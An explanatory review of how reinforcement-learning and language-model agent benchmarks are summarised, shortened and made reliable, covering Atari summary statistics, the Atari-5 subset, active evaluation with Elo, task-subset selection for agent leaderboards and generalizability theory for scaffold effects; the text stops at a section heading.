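The choice of summary can decide the ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports results for several algorithms on 56 games, with three runs each. Four of them, in multiples of the human score:

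| Algorithm | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| R2D2 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

IMPALA-Macro scores higher than IMPALA on the mean but lower on the interquartile mean, and the 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. More training runs would not settle which is better, because the two summaries measure different things.

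### Practice since 2025

The resampling study and the cost estimates are dated because they describe the algorithms and practices of 2021 and 2022. Recent papers report intervals, but they still use only three to five training runs per game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses five runs of 200 million frames for its main results and three shorter runs for side experiments. It reports the median, the interquartile mean, the mean and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target such as the human score), all with 95% intervals. Each run's score is its average over the last tenth of training. When the researchers instead averaged over all of training, which rewards fast learners, the algorithms IQN and Rainbow swapped places in the ranking.

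*MHWA* reports an interquartile mean of 0.884 of human level from three runs per game, with an interval from 0.736 to 1.031. Because the interval includes 1, it is still unclear after 42 training runs whether the agent reaches human level by this measure.

Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws new sets of runs, with replacement, from the existing runs and records how much the summary changes. With very few runs, the bootstrap understates the error. For a mean over many games with k runs each, the bootstrap variance is on average only (k − 1)/k of the true variance. At k = 3, the interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval misses the true value about 11% of the time.

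*Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning (training by reward), found much worse failures in its own experiments. It calls for at least 100 runs of each algorithm on each environment, which would take 20 to 50 times as much computation as usual. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that does not use Atari games, recommends fewer runs. The average width of the interval across its tasks fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and the paper reports little benefit from further runs on most tasks. But a narrow interval may not contain the right value. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, and the interval widened when 17 more runs gave different ones.

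An interval around an average is also a poor guide to what a single training run will produce. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the PPO algorithm 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, 30% of the runs failed, and even the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. That is the relevant figure for an engineer who can train only once.

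Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can play Atari games without a training run on each one, so the luck in their scores comes from the play itself. *AtariBench* (2026) stops every run after 30 seconds of play. When runs instead continued until the agent had lost all its lives, their length depended on the model and its strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores varied considerably more from run to run on both games in the comparison. The fixed limit also saves time, but it changes what the test measures, because an agent gets no credit for surviving beyond 30 seconds.

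### Five games in place of 57

With training runs so expensive, many researchers tested on a handful of games of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the handful that best predicts the full median. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each with scores on at least 40 games, and converted every normalised score x to

log₁₀(1 + max(0, x)),

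so that games with enormous scores would not dominate. For every possible set of five games, roughly 3.8 million sets, they then fitted a weighted sum of the five converted scores to the converted median over all the games. They kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fitting. The search took about an hour on an ordinary 12-core machine.

| Set | Games | Share of variance explained (R²) | Typical relative error |
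|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | The same three, Double Dunk, Q\*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | The same five and five more | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| An older set of seven | Chosen for an early paper on Atari agents | 0.756 | 38.9% |

The game Name This Game predicts the median better on its own than the seven games of the older set. Pong is nearly useless as a predictor because most algorithms reach its maximum score, and the hardest games are poor predictors because most algorithms score very low on them.

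Atari-5 takes less than a tenth of the computation of the full set. Running Rainbow once per game takes 1,200 processor hours on Atari-5, compared with 13,680 on the full set. A laboratory with enough computation for one run on each of the 57 games could instead make 11 runs on each of the five. More runs would not remove the error in predicting the full median from five games. For an absolute score, Atari-5 is therefore the better use of that computation only if random variation between single runs would make the full median uncertain by more than about 10%.

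The R² is also high largely because the algorithms vary so widely, with medians from below 100 to above 2,000. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13%. Among algorithms whose true medians have a standard deviation of only 10%, the reliability would be 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.13²), or 0.37. In one of Aitchison and colleagues' examples, IQN has a full median of 237 and Rainbow 227, but Atari-5 reverses their order, with estimates of 215 for IQN and 225 for Rainbow.

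Aitchison and colleagues tested Atari-5 on new data from a later paper that compared four algorithms. Atari-5 underestimated all four medians, by 19% on average. They suspected a difference in game settings, because Rainbow had also scored much lower in that paper than in their data. Relative to Rainbow, the average error was under 7%, and only one pair of algorithms swapped places in the ranking. They therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

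Bias is most likely when a new agent doesn't follow the patterns among the 62 old algorithms. In some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that most of those algorithms did no better than random play. Atari-5 predicts these games poorly, and an algorithm that improved only on them would not raise its score. Changing the rules has a similar effect. In Demon Attack, a short time limit favours agents that take risks, while a long one favours agents that stay alive. Go-Explore had almost four times the usual playing time, and Atari-5 overestimated its score by about 12%. Aitchison and colleagues recommend against using the set when settings change. A vision-language model that has never trained on the games might well be strong at different games, so it would need to be tested on many of them before anyone could trust the five-game weights for it.

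### Choosing the next game during the test

Atari-5 fixes its games in advance. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studied procedures that can choose the next game, and the agents that play it, during the test. The agents are already trained, so active evaluation reduces the number of plays but not the number of training runs.

In each round, the procedure picks one game and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and puts out a new ranking of all m agents. The ranking error is the number of pairs in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs, m(m − 1)/2. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so seven wrong pairs give an error of 0.25. For a tester who cares only about the best k agents, Lanctot and colleagues use

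α × (share of the top k missing) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs within the true top k in the wrong order),

with α = (m − k)/(m − 1). With eight agents and k = 3, missing one of the top three costs 0.24 even if everything else is right. At k = 8, only the order counts. They average the error over all rounds, which rewards procedures that find a good ranking early.

The comparison covered 17 procedures. Most draw games and agents at random and differ only in how they turn the results into a ranking. The simplest averages each agent's scores. Elo, the rating system from chess, uses only which agent scored higher. Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings so they contradict as few of the observed comparisons as possible. Other procedures treat comparisons or games as votes, and bandit methods sample promising agents more often.

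One set of trials used artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks. The other used scores that a program generated from published averages and standard deviations for eight players, including a random player and a human expert, on the 57 Atari games. These players have no true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 rankings from the individual games. The table converts their average errors over 10,000 rounds into the number of pairs, out of 28, ranked in the wrong order. The artificial tasks in the table mostly agree on the ranking.

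| Procedure | Artificial data | Atari data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Bandit on average scores | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Elo | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the artificial data, several procedures ranked the top three agents correctly within 2,000 rounds. When the agents' rankings differed more between tasks, errors fell more slowly, and Elo's average error for the top three rose from 0.009 to 0.050.

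Averaging did best on the artificial data but failed on Atari. Chance probably doesn't explain the failure, since each agent had about 2,500 scores by the end. Averaging ranks agents by the size of their leads, while the reference ranking counts the games in which one agent beats another. An agent with huge leads in a few games can therefore rank much higher by averaging than in the reference ranking, however many scores are collected.

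Few of the procedures adapt the choice of games. One method repeatedly selects a smaller set of games that represents the rankings found so far. It did best on artificial tasks that gave very different rankings, but its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so its advantage probably came from how it combined the results. On Atari, making it drop 22% of the games raised its ranking error from 0.014 to 0.023, and dropping 49% raised it to 0.038. The Atari version of Nash averaging, which favours games where the agents score badly, put about three pairs of agents in the wrong order on average. On 15 of the 57 games, the agents' order differs from the reference in at least eight pairs, and concentrating on such games biases the ranking.

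Lanctot and colleagues count every score as one sample, whether play took two minutes or thirty. This is harmless when comparing procedures that all draw games evenly, but a procedure that draws some games more often could look better or worse per hour than per sample.

### Why Elo did well

Elo gives each agent a rating θ and predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400)).

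A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The formula does not account for which game the two agents played. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and near-copies of an agent can distort the ratings.

Random sampling reduced much of this problem for Elo because each pair of agents met about 357 times over 10,000 rounds. With such a balanced schedule, the best-fitting ratings rank the agents by total wins, even if the formula predicts individual contests badly. Differences in how many points games award distorted the averages, but they don't affect wins. Elo's ranking can also settle sooner because it requires estimating only eight numbers, whereas a procedure that tracks every agent on every game requires 456.

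*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo and similar systems predicted the next result better than more complex ones in real contests, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. They did so even though results in several games do not follow Elo's model with fixed strengths.

To test the effect of copies, Lanctot and colleagues added eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents to the artificial data and ranked only the original eight. Elo's average error in the full order rose from 0.006 to 0.009. The error of Ranked Pairs, a voting method theoretically guaranteed to keep the same winner when copies are added, rose from 0.012 to 0.025. Part of the increase is unrelated to copying, because sixteen agents shared the same number of rounds, so each original agent got half as many scores.

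## Running language-model agents on a fraction of the tasks

Atari-5 replaced 57 games with five that predict the usual summary score. Testers of language-model agents would like a similar shortcut, because they pay for every task an agent attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on coding, web browsing, customer service and other work. Running one agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, and a single task cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Running one agent on all the benchmarks that Ndzomga used from this leaderboard cost about $800.

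Agent benchmarks are also hard to shorten because they contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, while question sets for language models often contain thousands.

### Random subsets and chosen subsets

A tester can draw tasks at random or use earlier agents' results to pick tasks that predict the full score. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of any new agent's full score, but the estimate varies a lot from one draw to another. A chosen subset can predict the full score more precisely if the new agent resembles the earlier ones.

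Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks about web pages and 40 about databases, and every earlier agent solved either all or none of the tasks in each group. A subset of one task from each group, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduces all the earlier scores exactly. A new agent solves half of the web tasks, including the one in the subset, and none of the database tasks. Its true score is 30%, but the subset gives 60%, and repeating the two tasks gives 60% again. Two random tasks would give 30% on average, with a standard error of 32 points. The tester can reduce that error by drawing more tasks, but can't detect the bias in the chosen pair from the earlier results.

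### Why tasks of middling difficulty tell agents apart best

Earlier results also show how hard each task is. Psychologists call the formula already given for an agent's chance of success, p, an item-response model. In its simplest form, with a = 1, p rises with ability θ at the rate p(1 − p). If a second agent has a slightly higher ability, θ + δ, its chance of success is therefore higher by about δ·p(1 − p). This difference is what the tester wants to detect. The random error of a single pass-fail result has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the difference and dividing it by the variance gives

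δ²·p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = δ²·p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is the task's information. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at p = 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, so it takes nearly three tasks with a 10% chance of success to provide as much information as one with a 50% chance. When δ = 0.5, the better agent solves 62% of the tasks that the other solves 50% of the time, but only 15% of those that the other solves 10% of the time.

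However, p is the chance for one agent, while a tester usually knows only the share of earlier agents that solved a task. A task with a 50% pass rate separates agents very well if the better half always succeed and the weaker half always fail, but not at all if every agent has a 50% chance, as might happen when the task depends on an unreliable website. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to estimate how sharply the chance of success rises with ability on each task, which requires results from many agents.

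### From 14,000 questions to 100

Researchers shortened question-answering tests for language models before they shortened tests for agents. Perlitz and colleagues, in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), studied how much computation the HELM benchmark could save without making its rankings unreliable, and recommended random sampling within its parts. *tinyBenchmarks* went further by choosing specific questions instead of sampling them at random. One of its methods groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's size.

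On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions, *tinyBenchmarks* estimated models' accuracy from 100 chosen questions with an average error below 2 points. For a model that answers 60% correctly, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take nearly 400. But the saving holds for models similar to those whose results were used to choose the questions.

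### Choosing each question during the test

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) gave different models different questions. They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Every test begins with the same question. After each answer, the procedure picks the most informative remaining question, as adaptive tests for people do. A right answer usually leads to a harder question, and a wrong answer to an easier one. The final score is the model's estimated ability rather than its percentage of right answers.

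Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks and six models, each saved at 61 to 94 stages of its training. They measured how far a model's predicted rank was from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. They also measured how much the score moved up and down between successive stages, divided by its overall change during training. This ratio is about 1 for a steadily rising score, and random error raises it. To see which part of the method helped, they also combined randomly chosen questions with ability scoring.

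| Questions | Rank distance: random, percentage score | Rank distance: random, ability score | Rank distance: adaptive | Movement: random, percentage score | Movement: random, ability score | Movement: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

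Most of the improvement in rank distance came from the ability score, and most of the reduction in movement came from choosing questions adaptively. The fixed set of 100 questions from *tinyBenchmarks* had a rank distance of 9.8, much better than 100 random questions, but its movement of 30.5 was worse than theirs. A chosen subset can therefore predict ranks well but give a noisy measure of one model's gradual progress.

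Adaptive choice also avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions separate models poorly. A set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 of them on average when chosen adaptively, compared with 0.75 when sampled at random. In another trial, the test stopped once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. One model needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

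The procedure estimates each question's difficulty from earlier models' results. All questions that none of those models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches these questions, and the estimates do not show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

### Models better than those seen before

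New models are often better than old ones, so Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). They compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from at most 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. In the first experiment, they treated a random three quarters of the models as known and the rest as new.

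Under these conditions, nearly all the methods did better than the plain average of a random sample, but choosing the questions carefully helped little. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 questions at random and fitted a regression to the known models, predicting their full scores from a weighted sum of the 50 results. This reduced the average error by 37%. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, and the best method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the error by 30%.

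The second experiment used the weaker models as the known ones and the strongest as the new ones. Most of the methods then failed to beat the plain average of a random sample. A regression fitted to weaker models learns how their results on a subset of tasks relate to their full scores, and that relationship may not hold for a better model. With image classifiers, for example, predictions fitted to models below 80% accuracy worked for similar models but were much less accurate for better ones.

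The exception was a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting, which works like the luck corrections in poker. A regression first uses the earlier models' results on each question to predict the new model's result. If the tester runs n of N questions, the estimate is

score on the sample + (1 − n/N) · (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample).

A model tested on 50 of 1,000 questions might answer 60% correctly, while the predictions average 55% for those questions and 50% for the other 950. The sample was probably too easy, so the estimate drops to 60 + 0.95 × (50 − 55), or about 55%. As in poker, poor predictions mainly add noise. The regression uses the same 50 results it corrects, so a small bias can remain, but it disappears as the sample grows.

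Zhang and colleagues found that this method consistently beat the plain average, even for new models stronger than the known ones, although the gains were modest and shrank as the new models' advantage grew. *BayesAME* (2026) reports a Bayesian version that does as well or better.

Careful selection may still be worthwhile if the tester has enough earlier results. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, picked questions one at a time, favouring those whose results correlate with the total score and overlap little with the questions already picked. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this approach gave smaller errors and better rankings than competing methods. It performed poorly with very few earlier models, which is a common situation for agents, since most of the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study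 had results from only 13 to 38 agents.

### Keeping the tasks that 30–70% of agents solve

Ndzomga tried running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, a rule that needs no fitted model. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In the largest benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solve tasks by typing commands. It had results from 101 agents on 23 scaffolds, with five runs of each task. The other seven, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had two scaffolds each and mostly a single run per task.

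The study compared the filter with other ways of choosing the same number of tasks, and never used an agent's own results to choose that agent's tasks. It divided the agents into known and new ones in five ways. In each table cell, the first figure comes from the method that did best on each benchmark, and the second is the average over all methods.

| New agents | Spearman correlation | Kendall's τ | R² |
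|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.74 |
| One agent at a time, known agents on the same scaffold | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.65 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.52 |
| All agents on a new scaffold | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.46 |

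The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical. Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair of agents in the two rankings. Without ties, a τ of 0.80 means 90% of the pairs are in the right order. R² measures how well the absolute scores are predicted. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

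With a new scaffold, the predicted rankings were nearly as accurate as before, but R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² became negative while the Spearman correlation stayed above 0.90. This can happen when a scaffold shifts all scores by a similar amount. If three agents are predicted from earlier results to score 25%, 38% and 50%, but score 35%, 48% and 60% with a better scaffold, the predicted order is exactly right but R² is only 0.04.

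A change of scaffold is probably not the whole explanation. R² was lowest for a random fifth of the agents, where scaffolds did not change systematically. A fifth of 13 agents is two or three. R² divides the prediction error by the variation among the agents being compared, so it can fall sharply when a small group happens to have similar scores. The first figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because nobody knows beforehand which selection method will do best on a benchmark.

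The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks. The next table compares the Spearman correlations for the tasks it kept, averaged over the five ways of dividing the agents, with those for 100 random subsets of the same size.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | Cut | Filter | Random, average ± standard deviation | Worst random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.980 | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.962 |
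| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.946 | 0.938 ± 0.015 | 0.872 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.920 | 0.903 ± 0.026 | 0.695 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 70% | 0.938 | 0.924 ± 0.033 | 0.700 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.944 | 0.860 ± 0.038 | 0.708 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.901 | 0.780 ± 0.050 | 0.588 |
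| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.921 | 0.808 ± 0.062 | 0.543 |

On the last three benchmarks, the filter did clearly better than a typical random subset. On the first four, its advantage was smaller than the usual variation among random subsets, and on Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most agents and repeated runs, it had no advantage. The filter does protect a tester from drawing an unlucky subset, which matters because averaging over 100 random subsets would save no money.

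Leaving out the hardest tasks accounts for most of the benefit. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the correlation was 0.91 for the tasks the filter selected, 0.89 for the same number of the easiest tasks, and 0.64 for the same number of the hardest. This fits the information formula, since nearly all agents fail the hardest tasks, so those tasks do little to distinguish between agents. The filter failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, because only 4 of its 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%.

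Ndzomga chose the 30–70% range before seeing how it performed, then tried wider and narrower ranges. Keeping tasks with pass rates of 10–90% gave correlations of about 0.98 but removed only about 30% of the tasks. A range of 45–55% removed about 90%, but the correlations were lower and much less consistent.

An agent's raw score on the tasks the filter keeps can be far from its score on the full benchmark. On CoreBench Hard, the filter kept 15 of the 45 tasks, and these were the 15 easiest, so an agent would usually score a much higher percentage on them than on all 45. Ndzomga recommends publishing either rankings alone or predicted full scores with intervals.

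The rule also requires results from earlier agents. Five to ten agents give usable pass rates, and about fifteen give stable ones. If a tester starts a new benchmark by running ten agents on every task and then runs ten more on 42% of the tasks, the total is equivalent to 14.2 full tests instead of 20. This saves 29%, half of the 58% that the filter removes.

### A 40-task version of a teamwork benchmark

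In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether choosing the tasks helps. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork, such as handling conflict, taking initiative and refusing a colleague's unsafe shortcut. Each task needs five runs: one with the agent alone, one in a team without problems and three in a team where a scripted colleague causes a problem. They tested 18 models, six of them also with more reasoning, for a total of 24 leaderboard entries.

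A smaller version of the test uses 40 tasks, five from each area. A search picked them one at a time, always adding the task that best reproduced the full score for its area. This version takes 200 runs instead of 1,200, or 17%. Across all 24 entries, its ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.95 with the full ranking, and its scores differed from the full scores by 2.3 points on average and 9.8 at most.

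These figures are flattering because the search had used the same 24 entries. Wu and colleagues therefore also chose 40 tasks from the results of half the entries and tested them on the other half, repeating this 40 times:

| 40 tasks | Kendall's τ | Average error in the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, tested on the entries used to choose them | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| Chosen, tested on other entries | 0.90 | 3.4 |
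| Random, with five from each area | 0.88 | 3.7 |

Choosing the tasks raised τ by 0.02, which is one more pair in the right order out of every hundred. The twelve entries form 66 pairs, so the gain is less than one pair. The error in the score fell by 8%, about as much as it would from drawing 46 random tasks instead of 40. Wu and colleagues conclude that almost any subset of this size with the same number of tasks from each area keeps most of the order. They still use the full set for their leaderboard.

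Even an error of 3.4 points is too large for comparing the best models, since the top six entries lie within 5.7 points of each other. Scores on the whole leaderboard range from 19 to 82, so a τ of 0.90 over that range mostly reflects easy comparisons between entries with very different scores.

Taking tasks from every area also protects the benchmark's coverage. At least 95% of the entries passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. A filter that keeps only tasks with pass rates of 30–70% would drop all 28. This would hardly change the ranking, but a tester measuring how often agents give in to unsafe pressure would lose many of the relevant tasks.

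### Comparing a subset with a benchmark that contains it

Ndzomga judged subsets by their agreement with the full benchmark, as did Wu and colleagues. But the full benchmark includes the subset's tasks. If an agent gets lucky on one of them, both scores go up, so they agree better than scores from separate tasks would.

A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let T be the variance of the agents' true scores and σ² the random variance of one result, and take a random n of N equally hard tasks. The covariance between the two scores is T + σ²/N, because the subset's luck is also in the full score. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives a correlation of

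√((T + σ²/N) / (T + σ²/n)).

If all agents are equally good, T is 0, but the correlation is still √(n/N). For 21 of 50 tasks, as in the SWE-bench example, that is 0.65, even though the agents' scores then differ only by luck. The table assumes that the agents solve about 60% of the tasks.

| Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Correlation with the 50 tasks that include the subset | Correlation with 50 new tasks |
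|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

A correlation of about 0.92, like the filter's on SWE-bench, could therefore drop to about 0.8 with new tasks of the same kind. The actual drop may be smaller, because real tasks differ in difficulty and their results vary less by chance. Ndzomga separates known agents from new ones, but this doesn't remove the overlap. A new agent's results don't affect which tasks are chosen, but its results on those tasks still count towards its full score.

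The full benchmark also has random error, so some of the ranking that the subset reproduces is due to chance. Ndzomga adds that flawed tasks and graders bias absolute scores on many agent benchmarks, but argues that rankings are less affected. This holds only if the flaws affect all agents similarly.

A fairer check would compare the subset with tasks outside it. Wu and colleagues did this for their two main sets, 160 public tasks and 80 that they keep private to detect models tuned to the public ones. The rankings from the two sets had a τ of 0.88. Random subsets of 40 tasks had the same τ with the full benchmark despite being much smaller, as one would expect if sharing tasks with the full benchmark inflates their agreement with it.

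### When pass rates go out of date

How much information a task provides depends on the agent being tested. An agent whose ability in the item-response model is 2 units above that of the earlier agents would solve tasks that the earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time between 76% and 95% of the time. The information from each of these tasks would fall from at least 0.21 to between 0.05 and 0.18. A task that the earlier agents solved only 10% of the time would now have a 45% chance of success and provide almost the maximum information, but the filter has removed it.

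Filtering can also bias the ranking. If two new agents do equally well on the tasks that were of medium difficulty for earlier agents, but one is much better on the hard tasks, they get the same score on the filtered test. A filter based on the average agent may therefore drop the tasks that would distinguish the strongest agents.

In Ndzomga's data, the filter worked well when change was gradual. On Terminal-Bench, the number of agents doubled from 50 to 101 in three and a half months, with 17 new kinds of scaffold, and the correlation for later agents was still 0.975. But models can improve faster than that, and Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after any large jump in ability. Of the 18 models Wu and colleagues tested in autumn 2026, 13 had come out in September or October.

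Ndzomga also advises occasional full runs at other times, and choosing new tasks if the Spearman correlation falls below 0.75. That limit is lenient, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 22% of pairs of agents are in the wrong order, compared with 10% at the τ of 0.80 for new scaffolds. A tester who mainly compares the leading agents should check the filter more often, using only those agents.

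### How much time and money fewer tasks save

If costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks, as Ndzomga assumed, the filter saves about $447 of a total of about $723 per agent on the six benchmarks with price data. The real saving depends on which tasks remain.

In the SWE-bench example, the filter keeps 21 of 50 tasks, and the full test costs $163. If the 21 kept tasks cost $5 each and the 29 removed tasks cost $2 each, removing 58% of the tasks saves only 36% of the cost. The saving could also exceed 58% if the removed tasks are hard ones that agents keep attempting until they reach a limit. The saving can't be calculated from pass rates alone, so testers need to record the cost and running time of every task. They could then also choose tasks by information per hour.

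If all tasks run in parallel, the cut saves real time only if it removes the slowest ones.

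## Agent leaderboards on which more tasks do not help

Cutting tasks from a benchmark does little harm if most of the error in its scores comes from other sources, such as the scaffold. A language model needs a scaffold to act as an agent, and a model that leads with one scaffold may trail with another, however many tasks it attempts. Adding tasks then makes the score for a given combination of model and scaffold more precise but reveals little more about the model itself.

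### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tests many models on the same benchmarks with the same software and records what each test costs. The software spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, so a benchmark takes hours instead of weeks. The first round covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

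The cost of testing an agent varied widely between benchmarks. It averaged $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that test to cost about $20,000. They also ran most of their tests only once, since repeating them to calculate confidence intervals would have cost too much.

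The choice of scaffold affected both cost and score. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with BrowserUse, although their scores differed by only two percentage points. Part of the cost difference reflects the two models' prices. For a ranking, it matters more that OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse. Testing all the models with BrowserUse alone would have favoured Claude, and adding tasks to the existing 300 would not have changed that.

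Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose scaffold, which usually scored lower than scaffolds designed for a single benchmark. If every model lost the same amount, the ranking would not change. To predict how much a ranking depends on scaffolds, a tester therefore has to separate score changes shared by all models from advantages that only some models get.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory makes this separation. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological tests, where the sources of error include the choice of questions and the people who mark the answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agent leaderboards, splitting the variation in results among models, tasks, scaffolds, benchmarks and their interactions.

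An interaction between model and scaffold is the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the separate effect of each. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks with one scaffold and 40% with another, while model B solves 50% with both. Both models average 50%, while the scaffolds average 55% and 45%. But A leads B by 10 points with the first scaffold and trails by 10 with the second, and this reversal is the interaction.

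For a single benchmark, write σ²_M for the variance between models, σ²_IM for the interaction between tasks and models, and σ²_MA for the interaction between models and scaffolds. The last part, σ²_e, combines luck within runs with any effect specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. If every model attempts n_i tasks with each of n_a scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

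σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i·n_a)).

More tasks shrink only the terms that contain n_i. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a).

The Spearman–Brown formula has no such ceiling below 1, because it assumes that lengthening a test averages out all of its error.

Once a tester has estimated the variances from existing results, the formula gives the expected reliability of a test that nobody has run yet. Take invented variances of 1 for models, 1 for the interaction between models and scaffolds, 2 for the interaction between tasks and models, and 8 for the remainder:

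| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.04 + 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 + 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.08 + 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.62 | 0.62 |

Doubling the scaffolds raises the reliability from 0.45 to 0.62, while no number of extra tasks can raise it above 0.50. Even if the tester halves the tasks to pay for the second scaffold, the result is better than unlimited tasks with one. In general, going from one scaffold to two beats any number of added tasks when

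σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_e/(2n_i) < σ²_MA/2.

With 50 tasks, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.5. With five tasks, the left side would be 1.2, and adding tasks could still be the better choice.

### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

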